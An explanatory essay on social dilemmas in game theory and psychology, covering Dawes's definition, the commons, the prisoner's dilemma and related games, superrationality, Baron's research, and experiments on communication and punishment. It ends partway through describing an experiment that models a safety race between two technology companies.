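# Social dilemmas, and whether the AI race is one

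## What a social dilemma is

In a social dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have used the idea to study air pollution, overfishing, arms races and, more recently, the competition to build advanced AI.

In *Social Dilemmas* (1980), the psychologist Robyn Dawes gives an example from Eugene, Oregon, where residents were asked to walk or cycle during pollution alerts. One car adds almost nothing to the smog, so a resident who drives gets to work faster and breathes much the same air as if they had cycled. A resident who cycles still breathes the exhaust of everyone who drives. Driving is therefore the better choice for each resident, but if they all drive, they are all worse off than if they had all cycled.

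Dawes turned this pattern into a definition. To cooperate is to make the choice that serves the group, and to defect is to make the choice that serves oneself at the group's expense. Suppose that N people each choose one or the other, and that what a person receives depends only on that choice and on how many people cooperate. Let D(m) be the payoff to a defector when m people cooperate, and C(m) the payoff to a cooperator when m people cooperate, counting that cooperator. A social dilemma is a game that meets two conditions:

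- D(m) > C(m + 1), for every m from 0 to N − 1
- C(N) > D(0)

The top inequality uses "m + 1" because a player who sees m others cooperating can either defect, which leaves m cooperators, or cooperate, which makes m + 1. Under this inequality, defecting is better for the player however many others cooperate, so game theorists call it dominant. If every player defects, the result is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Dawes calls this equilibrium deficient because, by the bottom inequality, every player would prefer the outcome in which all cooperate.

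A game is a social dilemma in Dawes's sense only if defecting is better for each player than cooperating for every m, the number of other players who cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes an election that doesn't meet this condition, in which 25 supporters of a candidate need 13 votes to win. Staying at home is better for a supporter if fewer or more than twelve others vote. But if exactly twelve others vote, the supporter's vote wins the election and is worth the trouble. Defection is therefore not dominant, and the game isn't a social dilemma in Dawes's sense, although it feels like one to a voter who doesn't know how many others will turn out.

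Payoffs in this definition are external rewards such as money, comfort or safety. People also care about other things, such as their conscience, so knowing that the payoffs form a dilemma is not enough to predict what anyone will do.

### Taking and giving

Dawes illustrated the definition with two laboratory games. In the "take some" game, three players each hold up a red or a blue poker chip. A blue chip earns its holder $1. A red chip earns its holder $3, but each of the three players, including the holder, pays a $1 fine for it. If m players hold up blue chips, everyone pays 3 − m dollars in fines, so a player with a red chip ends up with m dollars and a player with a blue chip with m − 2.

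If both of the other players show blue, a player gets $2 for showing red and $1 for showing blue. If only one of them shows blue, the player gets $1 for red and nothing for blue. If neither does, the player gets nothing for red and loses $1 for blue. Each player is therefore always $1 better off showing red, but if all three do, they each get nothing, when they could each have had $1 by all showing blue.

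The "give some" game has five players. Each can keep $8 or have the experimenter give $3 to each of the other four. With m givers, a keeper receives 8 + 3m dollars and a giver receives 3(m − 1), since a giver gets nothing from their own gift. Whatever the others do, a player gets $8 more by keeping than by giving. But each player gets $12 if all give and only $8 if all keep.

The poker-chip game follows the pattern of a commons dilemma, a social dilemma in which people take from a shared resource, and Dawes compares choosing the red chip to deciding to pollute. The "give some" game follows the pattern of a public goods game, in which people contribute to something that benefits everyone, including those who don't contribute. The two games differ more in how they are described than in their mathematics. In an earlier paper, *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making*, Dawes (1974)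 wrote the commons dilemma as a general formula in which each defector gains d over what universal cooperation pays, and the group pays a fine of d + λ for each defection, split equally. In the poker-chip game, d is $2 and λ is $1. The "give some" game fits the same formula if the baseline is the $12 each player would get if everyone gave, and keeping counts as a gain of $11 that costs the group $15.

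The formula also shows that the advantage of defecting grows with the size of the group. It equals d − (d + λ)/N, because the defector pays only one share of the fine. With the poker-chip values, that is $1 among three players, $1.90 among thirty and $1.99 among three hundred. Dawes found the same effect in a model of union membership by the psychologist David Messick, in which the chance that the union succeeds equals the share of workers who join. A worker gains by joining only if the value of success to that worker, divided by the number of workers, exceeds the cost of joining. If success were worth $1,000 to each worker and joining cost $20, a workforce of forty would have no dilemma, while in a workforce of sixty each worker would do better to stay out.

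The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma between two people. In the usual story, prosecutors separate two robbers and offer each the same bargain. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five years, and if neither does, each serves one. Confessing is better for each robber whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years when they could have served one. Dawes proved that any "take some" or "give some" game is identical to one in which each player plays a two-person prisoner's dilemma against every other player at the same time. In each pair of the five-person giving game, for instance, both players get $3 if both give and $2 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver gets nothing and the other gets $5.

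### The herders and the butcher

The best-known commons is the open pasture that the biologist Garrett Hardin described in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds of its sale, which Hardin values at nearly +1. He puts the harm from overgrazing at −1, but all the herders share it, so the one who added the animal bears only a fraction. Every herder reasons the same way and keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

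This arithmetic does not yet produce a dilemma. If each added animal brings its owner a gain of 1 and causes a loss of 1 shared among all the herders, then when everybody adds an animal the gains and losses roughly cancel. Dawes noted that the group must lose more than the herder gains, which Hardin's talk of ruin implies. In Dawes's example, a pasture feeds ten bulls of 1,000 pounds, one for each owner. With an eleventh bull, each weighs only 900 pounds. The owner who added it now has 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, while the nine others have lost 100 pounds each and the total has fallen from 10,000 pounds to 9,900. If each further bull reduced the total by another 100 pounds, ten owners who each added one would finish with two bulls of 450 pounds apiece, or 900 pounds per owner instead of the original 1,000.

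Even with this correction, real pastures may fit the definition only loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a few cows do no noticeable harm to a pasture, and that one more can hardly damage a pasture that is already bare. A herder then always earns at least as much by grazing as by abstaining, but the herders' total income is highest when some of them still graze. A rule that pushed everyone to "cooperate" by abstaining would therefore restrict grazing too much.

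Dawes compared Hardin's herders with Adam Smith's butcher, brewer and baker, who provide our dinner out of regard for their own interest. He thought Hardin's and Smith's accounts were compatible because they describe different situations. The baker helps his customers by pursuing profit, but a herder who pursues profit harms the other herders by more than he gains.

Economists call these effects externalities, meaning that one person's behaviour changes the situation of others without their explicit agreement. An externality can be positive, like the baker's, and even a negative one does not always create a dilemma. Suppose an extra bull gained its owner 800 pounds but made the other owners lose 500 pounds in total. If every owner added one, each would gain 800 pounds from their own bull and lose 500 because of the others', for a net gain of 300 pounds.

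Dawes's definition compares only what the same person would receive under different outcomes. Defining social dilemmas as cases where the harm to others exceeds the gain to oneself would require a common scale for different people's gains and losses, such as a way to weigh a driver's time against a cyclist's sore lungs. Applying Dawes's definition does require checking the outcomes for every player. He gives the example of industries that profit so much from polluting, and suffer so little from the dirty air, that they do better when everyone pollutes than when nobody does. Universal pollution is then not deficient for those industries, so the situation does not meet the definition, however much it harms their neighbours.

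The term "social trap" comes from John Platt's 1973 article *Social Traps* and covers behaviour that brings an immediate reward and a later penalty. Unlike a social dilemma, a trap can involve just one person, such as a smoker who enjoys cigarettes now and develops lung cancer in thirty years. Platt also counted Hardin's commons as a trap, where private gain stands against collective loss, and Dawes agreed that most social dilemmas are traps. The poker-chip game is an exception because it is over in a minute and involves no delay. Other exceptions are dilemmas in which so many people are defecting that defecting brings no reward even at first and is only less bad than cooperating.

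### Four games for two players

With two players, each player has four possible payoffs, which have standard names. T is the temptation, the payoff for defecting while the other cooperates. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating while the other defects. Dawes's conditions then reduce to T > R, P > S and R > P, so T > R > P > S. Small changes in that order produce quite different games.

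| Game | Payoffs, best to worst | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Do both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | Defect | Defect | Yes |
| Stag hunt | R, T, P, S | Cooperate | Defect | Yes |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | Defect | Cooperate | Yes |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | Defect | Defect | No |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns each hunter a payoff of 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, and 0 for hunting the stag alone. (T and P are equal in this version, which doesn't change the character of the game.) Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection. The hunters can miss the outcome they both prefer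 because they don't trust each other enough. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so hunts the hare.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road. Each wants to hold course while the other swerves, but a collision is the worst outcome for both, so if one driver will not swerve, the other does best to swerve.

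These games help distinguish two reasons people defect: greed, which is the wish to profit from another's cooperation, and fear of being the only one who cooperates. The prisoner's dilemma involves both. In the stag hunt the only reason to defect is fear, and in chicken it is greed. A believable promise to cooperate therefore removes the reason to defect in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the player who hears it still earns more by defecting.

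Deadlock looks like the prisoner's dilemma from outside, because in both games everybody defects. Wikipedia's *Deadlock (game theory)* uses payoffs of 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual defection, 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for cooperating alone. Both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so an agreement to cooperate offers no joint gain. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) gave the example that if the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred an arms race to arms control, conflict would be inevitable. He passed on a warning from Harrison Wagner, another international relations scholar, to consider deadlock before puzzling over why two rivals failed to realise a common interest, since they may not have had one. An observer cannot tell which game rivals are in just by watching them race, and needs evidence about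 how they rank mutual restraint against a mutual race.

Researchers disagree about which of these games are social dilemmas. Under Dawes's definition, only the prisoner's dilemma is one, because the stag hunt and chicken have no dominant choice and deadlock has no deficient outcome. *The psychology of social dilemmas* (Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013) drops the requirement of a dominant choice. It requires only that a non-cooperative choice is "(at times) tempting" to each individual and that all are worse off if everyone makes it. This definition includes the stag hunt and chicken but still excludes deadlock. It also takes time into account, because the selfish choice often benefits the individual immediately while the harm to the group comes later.

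Van Lange and colleagues defend the wider definition by arguing that both games it adds, chicken and the stag hunt, keep the clash between individual and collective interest. This seems right for chicken but is less clear for the stag hunt. They say a hunter might be tempted to defect because of an expectation that the other will compete, or a desire to beat the other that outweighs the wish for a good result. The expectation is a real feature of the game, but a hunter who mainly wants to win no longer ranks a shared stag first, and so is not really playing a stag hunt. The narrow definition is useful because it separates problems that need different remedies, since reassurance can be enough in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. The wider one is closer to how people talk about cooperation when they don't know the exact payoffs, which is most of the time.

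### Why two players are a poor model of many

Most of the early experiments had the same two people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Dawes guessed that psychologists had reported more than a thousand of these experiments, and he left them all out of his review. In a two-person game, all the harm from a defection falls on one identifiable victim, whereas a driver in Eugene spreads the harm thinly over a city. Each player also knows for certain what the other did, while a defector in a crowd can often stay anonymous.

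His main reason was that two players who meet repeatedly can train each other by answering defection with defection in the next round and cooperation with cooperation. When a player's choice affects what the other does next, defection may stop being dominant, and Dawes cites a 1967 argument by Amnon Rapoport that the repeated game is then not a dilemma. A resident of Eugene can't train others this way, because one person's decision to drive on Tuesday will not teach any particular neighbour to cycle on Wednesday.

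The objection is strongest for large, anonymous groups. Dawes allowed that some of this mutual training may survive with three or four players, though in a weaker form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about homeowners around a lake. Each month, they decide again whether to fertilise their gardens, having seen what their neighbours did and how it affected the water. Repeated decisions like these can make cooperation possible in a way that a single simultaneous choice does not.

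## Whether it is rational to defect

The usual argument for defecting in a social dilemma rests on three premises:

- A rational person makes the choice that brings them the highest payoff.
- Defecting pays each person more than cooperating, whatever the others do.
- One person's choice has no influence on what the others choose.

By definition, defecting is the dominant choice in a social dilemma, meaning that each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. Anyone who thinks that cooperating can be rational therefore has to question the assumption that players are self-interested or the assumption that one player's choice doesn't influence the others' choices.

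### Payoffs and utilities

The psychologist Jonathan Baron uses a game in his lecture notes on social dilemmas. Each student writes C or D. C gives every other student $1, and D gives $1 to the student who wrote it. A student always gets $1 more by writing D than by writing C. But in a class of 20, each student gets $19 if everyone writes C and $1 if everyone writes D.

Dawes distinguished payoffs, such as dollars, from utilities, which include everything that guides a person's choice, such as social norms and concern for others. He thought few people would take $500 and leave a friend with nothing when they could have $498 each. Someone who gives up the extra $2 has not made a mistake. Similarly, a student who would rather see 19 classmates get a dollar than get one personally faces a dilemma in dollars but not in utilities.

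The premise about self-interest depends on whether "payoff" means money or utility. If it means money, the premise implies that caring about a friend is irrational, which is hard to believe. If it means utility, the premise is much more plausible, but a table of dollar amounts no longer proves that defecting is dominant. The argument works only for players who would still prefer to defect after counting everything they care about.

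Dawes treated it as true by definition that people choose whatever has the most utility for them, which would mean that nobody could choose wrongly. In *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, Baron (1996) avoids this problem by measuring people's goals through their judgments of outcomes instead of their choices. A choice that conflicts with the person's own goals is then evidence of an error.

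In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed whether it is rational for completely selfish people, such as a student who really wants only the dollar, to defect. The self-interest theory tells each of us to do what is best for ourselves. Parfit called it collectively self-defeating because, if everyone in a dilemma follows it successfully, everyone does worse by its own standard than if nobody had. In Baron's game, each student leaves with $1 instead of $19 when all of them write D. Parfit did not think this refuted the theory, because it is meant to guide individuals, and each student who writes D ends up a dollar richer than if that student had written C. He thought the same defect would be more serious in a moral code, which is meant for everyone to follow.

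### Baron's standard

Baron distinguishes three kinds of account of decision making. A normative account gives the standard for judging a decision, a descriptive account explains how people actually decide, and a prescriptive account offers practical advice for deciding better. His normative standard is utilitarian, meaning the best choice is the one that does most to achieve everyone's goals, counting each person equally. In the classroom game, C produces $19 and D produces $1, so C is the better choice by this standard.

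In a chapter called *Self-other conflict*, Baron (1993) describes social dilemmas as conflicts between a person's own utility and everyone's total utility. Calculating that total requires a common scale for different people's gains and losses, which Dawes's definition does not need.

To justify the utilitarian standard, Baron asks which norms people would urge on each other if they had no moral commitments yet but still had selfish goals and cared to some extent about other people's goals. Suppose you can persuade one person to do an extra amount of good, G, for you and for each of N other people, and that you value each of those people's good at a fraction A of your own. Persuading that person is then worth G + AGN to you. If A is a tenth and N is 1,000, the total is 101G, of which 100G comes from the benefit to others. People who care about each other even slightly therefore have a strong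 reason to promote norms of helping.

This argument has less force against someone who cares about nobody else. Baron himself says that self-interest cannot rationally motivate people to follow a norm of self-sacrifice, and that the case for counting everyone equally needs further defence. His argument explains why people with some concern for others would want a norm of cooperation, but it does not show that the selfish student is making a mistake.

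Most people are somewhere between selfish and impartial. Baron (1997), in *Political action vs. voluntarism in social dilemmas and aid for the needy*, models them by giving extra weight to the person's own interests, although he thinks this weighting has serious problems as a normative standard. Suppose a student values a dollar for a classmate w times as much as a dollar for themselves. Writing C is worth 19w to the student and writing D is worth 1, so they should cooperate if w is greater than 1/19, or about five cents on the dollar. In a class of 200, the threshold falls to 1/199 because each C helps more people.

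This calculation doesn't depend on what the others write, because each C always adds $19 to the classmates' winnings and costs its writer $1. A student above the threshold should therefore cooperate even when certain that everyone else will write D. The others' choices would matter if contributions achieved nothing until enough people had made them.

### Does one person's choice count as evidence?

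Some arguments for cooperation do not depend on caring about others. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a game he ran by letter with twenty friends. Each had to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect), and the choice counted as a move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got $5 and left the cooperator with nothing. Each player would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected, while a lone defector would get $95. Hofstadter told his friends to care only about making as much money for themselves as possible, and not to consult each other.

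Five of the first seven friends he reports on defected, and one of the two cooperators had flipped a coin. Sidney Nagel, who defected, had lost sleep over the choice but concluded that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does".

Hofstadter thought Nagel had missed that people who reason correctly will reach the same answer even if they don't influence each other. Two schoolchildren in distant counties, for example, will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. If reasoning alone determines how to answer the letter, all rational players will cooperate or all will defect. They do better if they all cooperate, so Hofstadter thought they should. He called people who reason this way superrational. A passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Hofstadter's Superrationality* makes clear that he was not proposing "any mystical kind of causality".

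The standard reply is that this confuses evidence with influence. My cooperation may be a sign that people like me are cooperating, but it does not make them cooperate. Whatever the other nineteen friends chose, a player would get between $19 and $38 more by defecting. The players' similarity also does not establish which choice they will share. If the argument from dominance is sound, rational players will all defect, so they could never have received $57 each.

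Philosophers disagree about whether evidence of this kind should affect a choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it brings about, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by the outcome one should expect given that one has done it. For an evidential reasoner, whether to cooperate depends on how alike the players are. Suppose that each other player has a chance p of choosing as I do, whichever choice I make. Against each of them I can expect $3p if I cooperate and $(5 − 4p) if I defect, so cooperating is better when p is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. Hofstadter's first seven friends were less alike than that, since only 11 of their 21 possible pairs made the same choice. His argument is much stronger for a player who faces an exact copy of themselves than for twenty bright people with different habits of thought.

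People seem to treat their own actions as evidence in this way. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 students hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. They told some students that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a long life, and told others the opposite. The students' tolerance tended to shift in the direction they had been told was a sign of a long life, although holding an arm in water could not lengthen anyone's life.

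In a second experiment, students imagined an election. They were more willing to vote after reading that turnout among each party's supporters would decide the result than after reading that uncommitted voters would decide it. In the version about supporters, a student could think, "If I vote, people like me will vote too," which psychologists call the voters' illusion.

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma in 1992. According to Baron's lecture notes, 97% of subjects defected when they knew their partner had defected, and 84% defected when they knew their partner had cooperated, but only 63% defected when they didn't know. A person who would defect in either case has no obvious reason to cooperate just because they don't know which case they are in. Concern for the partner does not explain the pattern well, since that concern should not disappear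 when the partner turns out to have cooperated.

Shafir and Tversky proposed that people who don't know their partner's choice act as if their own choice could still affect it. But an evidential reasoner could choose the same way without any confusion about causes, because their own choice may be evidence of the partner's until they learn what the partner did. After that, it gives them no further evidence, so they should defect. These experiments therefore describe how people reason and cannot settle which decision theory is correct.

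### Mistaking the group's interest for one's own

Other people cooperate because they think it will benefit them. A questionnaire in *The Illusion of Morality as Self-Interest* (Baron, 1997) asked subjects to imagine being one of 1,000 people fishing a declining stock. The fish would last two more years if nobody cut back, and about one year longer for every 100 people who halved their catch.

A person who cuts back when nobody else does loses nearly half their income from the remaining fish. The fishing lasts about a hundredth of a year longer, but that person's total catch falls from two normal years' worth to just over one. The other 999 people together gain about ten years' worth, so restraint is worthwhile for anyone who values another person's catch at more than a tenth of their own. Despite the loss to themselves, 29% of subjects thought that cutting back would help them financially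 in the long run.

Baron calls this the self-interest illusion, and often found it in large dilemmas with delayed benefits, such as overfishing and pollution. Some of the 29% may have been thinking about what would happen if everyone cut back. Baron noticed that many subjects treated restraint as a kind of contract, in which each person would cut back if the others did. But the scenario included no such contract, since nobody would know how much anyone else caught.

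The kind of false belief that leads people to save fish can be more harmful when one group's gain is another group's loss. Baron uses "parochialism" to mean the tendency to help one's own group even when outsiders lose more than the group gains. In an experiment by Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef (1994), which Baron describes in his notes, people contributed to their group 55% of the time when doing so hurt another group, but only 27% of the time when it had no effect on the other group. The groups were arbitrary, so old loyalties cannot explain the difference.

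Baron suspected that the self-interest illusion was partly responsible for parochialism. People easily mistake "this helps my group" for "this helps me", especially when a rival group makes their own more noticeable. *Confusion of Group Interest and Self-Interest in Parochial Cooperation* (Baron, 2001) reported two online experiments in which more parochial people also had a stronger self-interest illusion. When subjects were asked to calculate the gains and losses, both the illusion and the parochialism became weaker. This suggests, more strongly than the correlation alone, that the illusion causes some of the parochialism. It does not account for all of it, since some people may simply care more about their own group.

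A utilitarian would not welcome every increase in cooperation, because a sacrifice for one's group can leave both the person who makes it and the world as a whole worse off.

### Government as a second-order dilemma

People can change the rules so that everyone has to cooperate, instead of relying on voluntary sacrifice. Baron gives the example of someone who learns that their favourite breakfast cereal is made in a way that pollutes. They can switch to a more expensive brand, or write to their representatives to ask for a ban. The ban would solve the original dilemma, but getting it passed is what Baron calls a second-order social dilemma, because everyone benefits from a good law whether or not they helped to pass it.

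For people who care somewhat about others, the second-order dilemma can be much easier to solve. Suppose a sacrifice costs each person $500 and produces $1,500 of benefits, spread across a country of 100 million voters. Someone should make the sacrifice voluntarily only if they value a dollar to another person at more than about a third of a dollar to themselves. A law that forced everyone to make it would leave each person $1,000 better off. If a single vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding whether the law passes, the voter's own expected gain is a thousandth of a cent, but the expected gain to everyone else is about $1,000. If voting takes $20 worth of time, then voting is worthwhile for anyone who values a stranger's dollar at more than two cents.

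A person who values it at ten cents should therefore vote for the law but not make the sacrifice alone. This may look hypocritical, and opponents of higher taxes often ask their supporters why they don't just pay more. Baron answers that advocacy requires a smaller sacrifice and can do as much good. Advocacy has this advantage only for people who are partly selfish. Someone completely selfish would neither vote for the law nor make the sacrifice, while a perfect utilitarian would value the two about equally, apart from the effort of voting.

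The weakest part of the calculation is its estimate of the chance of casting the deciding vote. Baron assumes this chance is about one divided by the number of voters, but it could be far smaller in a one-sided election. He replies that politicians also respond to the size of a majority, so a vote can matter without being decisive. That is plausible, though he admits he cannot prove it.

An experiment by Reiner Eichenberger and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1998) gives some support to the idea that voting makes people more generous. In one version, called the gangster game, players deciding alone left 24.1% of the money for the other person, according to Baron's notes. When players voted on the amount, they left 42.2%, close to what they considered fair. One explanation is that generosity costs less when a single vote will probably not decide the outcome.

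Voters can be parochial too. In *Approval voting and parochialism*, Baron, Altman and Kroll (2005) gave subjects three hypothetical proposals. One favoured their own group, one favoured another group, and the third was a compromise that helped both groups by more than the average of the other two. With one vote each, most people chose the proposal that favoured their own group, although it hurt the other group more than it helped theirs. When they could approve two proposals, they tended to approve the compromise as well, which made it more likely to win. A later study of 4,846 people, *Prosociality in the economic dictator game is associated with less parochialism*, found that those who gave more money to an anonymous stranger were also more willing to vote for a compromise between groups.

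Even a well-designed law has to be enforced. Dawes pointed out that rewards and coercion use up some of the gains from cooperation, so everyone ends up with less than if they had cooperated freely. His example is a collective farm that spends part of its produce on a police agent to stop workers selling food privately. The farm loses the food that pays the agent and the work the agent could have done in the fields. In the example of the law worth $1,000 to each person, enforcement that cost more than $1,000 per person would leave everyone worse off than if they had all kept defecting.

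## What makes people cooperate in experiments

A group whose members cooperate voluntarily doesn't have to enforce cooperation. Many people do cooperate voluntarily in laboratory dilemmas, but how many depends heavily on what happens before they choose.

### Ten minutes of discussion

In 1977, Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee had groups of eight people play a social dilemma once, for real money. Each defector received $1.50 for every cooperator in the group, and a player ended up with $8 less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the others did. The players got $2.50 each if all eight cooperated and nothing if all eight defected. If only one defected, that player got $10.50 and the other seven got $1 each.

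The researchers varied what the groups did before choosing:

| Before the choice | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| No communication | 30% |
| Ten minutes of talk about an unrelated topic | 32% |
| Discussion of the dilemma | 72% |
| Discussion of the dilemma, then a public promise from each player | 71% |

Talking about the dilemma more than doubled the rate of cooperation. People may be kinder to those they have got to know, but a brief acquaintance isn't enough to explain the increase, because groups that spent ten minutes estimating the incomes of people in Eugene cooperated hardly more than groups that never spoke.

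Adding public promises to the discussion did not increase cooperation. Every player promised to cooperate, as someone planning to defect also would, so the promises gave no information about who would cooperate. About 29% of players broke theirs. However, the experimenters had demanded these promises, and voluntary ones may have more effect. The experiment also doesn't show why the discussion worked. It may have helped people understand the dilemma better, or trust that the others would cooperate.

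The players took the game seriously. Some warned that anyone who defected would have to live with it for the rest of their life, and some wanted to leave by the back door to avoid the people who had double-crossed them. When the researchers revealed everyone's choices in a pilot session, the three defectors stayed behind until the angry cooperators had gone.

In most of the other experiments Dawes reviewed, people also cooperated more when they could talk. Bonacich allowed discussion in five-person groups and found cooperation rates of 93% and 94% in two studies, although he ran no silent groups for comparison. Caldwell, who asked players to pretend each point was worth a dollar, found no significant increase from talk alone.

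### Sermons, witnesses and group size

Players in the 1977 discussions often raised moral arguments, so Dawes and his colleagues tried making such arguments themselves. In Santa Barbara and in Eugene, an experimenter delivered a 938-word sermon on group benefit, exploitation, whales and ethics to players who could not communicate. These players cooperated about as often as those in the earlier discussion groups. It is hard to know why, because the sermon combined moral appeals with logic and social pressure, and may have made the experimenter's wishes obvious.

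In three studies, people also cooperated more when others could see what they chose, but the differences and the payments were both modest. Dawes suspected that publicity would matter much more with serious money at stake.

Larger groups seemed to cooperate less, although most studies that compared group sizes had also changed the payoffs. In the most careful comparison, Bonacich and his colleagues used groups of three, six and nine. They held constant both the personal gain from defecting and the amount each additional cooperator added to everyone else's payoff. Cooperation still fell as the groups grew, which the researchers had not expected.

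### Fear or greed

Three of the studies asked players what they thought the others would do. Greedy players should be more likely to defect when they expect others to cooperate, because there is more to take, while fearful players should be more likely to defect when they expect others to defect. In all three, players who expected others to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate, which suggests that fear was the stronger motive.

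In the 1977 game, cooperating cost $8 whatever the others did, so this fear did not come from any change in that cost. But a cooperator was left with $2.50 if everyone cooperated, while the payoff formula gave a negative amount if two people defected. Dawes concluded that people will give up money for the sake of fairness or conscience if they don't end up too badly off.

The causation could also run the other way. Like the students in Quattrone and Tversky's imaginary election, people may treat their own choice as a sign of what others will do, so that deciding to cooperate makes them optimistic. Shafir and Tversky's prisoner's dilemma experiment avoids this problem because some players knew their partner's choice before making their own. These players cooperated somewhat more often when their partner had cooperated than when their partner had defected. But most still defected when they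 knew their partner had cooperated and they had nothing to fear, so greed also played a part.

Dawes ended his review by suggesting that cooperation depends on knowledge, morality and trust. People must understand the dilemma well enough to think about more than the payoffs, care about something besides money, and have some reason to expect others to cooperate. The evidence about knowledge was the thinnest. In a study by Marwell and Ames, high school students had at least three days to decide how to invest tokens and put far more into a group fund than economic theory predicted. Dawes thought the extra time had let them consider fairness, but he was guessing from a comparison with other experiments, in which people typically had ten minutes.

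He also called the experiments "lousy simulations" of the dilemmas most people care about. Those dilemmas involve thousands or millions of people, who cannot all sit round a table and mostly do not share the background of American students. He still thought the experiments were useful for testing general ideas about why people cooperate. An experiment can show, for instance, that discussion changes how people treat a real dilemma over $8, though it cannot show how to save a fishery.

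### What later research found

In 1995, David Sally combined experiments on communication in a meta-analysis, *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. *Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) is a much broader meta-analysis and covers 2,340 records of cooperation among strangers in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games.

Dawes's claim about communication has held up, though the average effect looks smaller than in his own experiment. One of the models in the *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* implies that if 30% of people cooperate without communication, about 42% would with it. This estimate comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways, which could hide some of the effect. Communication also made more difference when individual and group interests conflicted more sharply, as they did in the 1977 game, where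 defecting gained a player $8 and full cooperation paid only $2.50.

The claim about group size has less support. Jin and colleagues found no significant relationship between group size and cooperation. In public goods games, when they accounted for how much each contribution returned to every player, larger groups were if anything slightly more cooperative, possibly because each contribution helps more people in a larger group, as in Baron's classroom game.

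Dawes had also wondered whether results from games with trivial payments would hold in games with serious ones. The meta-analysis found no clear difference in cooperation between experiments that paid people according to their choices and those that didn't. This is reassuring about experiments with small stakes, but it doesn't show what people would do if they could lose their livelihood.

### When punishment backfires

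In many public goods games, players can contribute money to a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to every player, so the contributor loses 60 cents while the group as a whole gains 60 cents.

Around 2000, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied versions of the game in which players could pay to reduce each other's earnings. Players contributed more when they could punish free riders this way. Punishing is a second-order dilemma, since only the punisher pays for it but everyone benefits if the free rider starts contributing.

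Jin and colleagues combined 91 studies of punishment and found that it raised cooperation by 0.6 standard deviations on average, a moderate effect. But the results varied so much that the researchers would expect a new study to find anything from a decrease of 0.6 standard deviations to an increase of 1.8.

Punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group poorer, because both the person who imposes it and the person who receives it lose money. Several studies from around 2008 found such losses. To find out when they occur, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues ran games with 7,100 people, described in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025). They varied 14 features of the game at once, including the number of players, the number of rounds and whether players could chat, and ran each version with and without punishment.

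Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the money players had. The researchers measured group earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. Punishment reduced average earnings on this scale from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second set of 20 versions, which they repeated 8 to 12 times each, earnings fell only from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference that could be due to chance.

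The effect of punishment varied far more between versions than these averages suggest. In the second set, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in the most favourable version and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in the least favourable. The most extreme results in any set of 20 are partly luck, but the overall variation was greater than chance would explain. The best single predictor of how well punishment worked was whether the players could communicate.

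These results support Dawes's warning that coercion uses up the gains from cooperation, at least when players punish each other. They are weaker evidence about courts and police, because individual citizens don't usually decide whom to fine. The groups without punishment were also already contributing 73%, so punishment had limited room to raise contributions.

### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) used a game to study the pressure to develop technology quickly. They paired people online and asked each to represent a company competing for "technological supremacy". The instructions described the product as a technology and did not mention AI.

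In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company one step forward and Unsafe moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied split it.

Companies that won or tied, but not those that lost, also risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a company that chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced half the maximum risk.

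Players also earned a small amount in every round. If both chose Unsafe, each got 2 units, and if both chose Safe, each got 1. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. A single round is therefore a deadlock, because both players earn more when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe.

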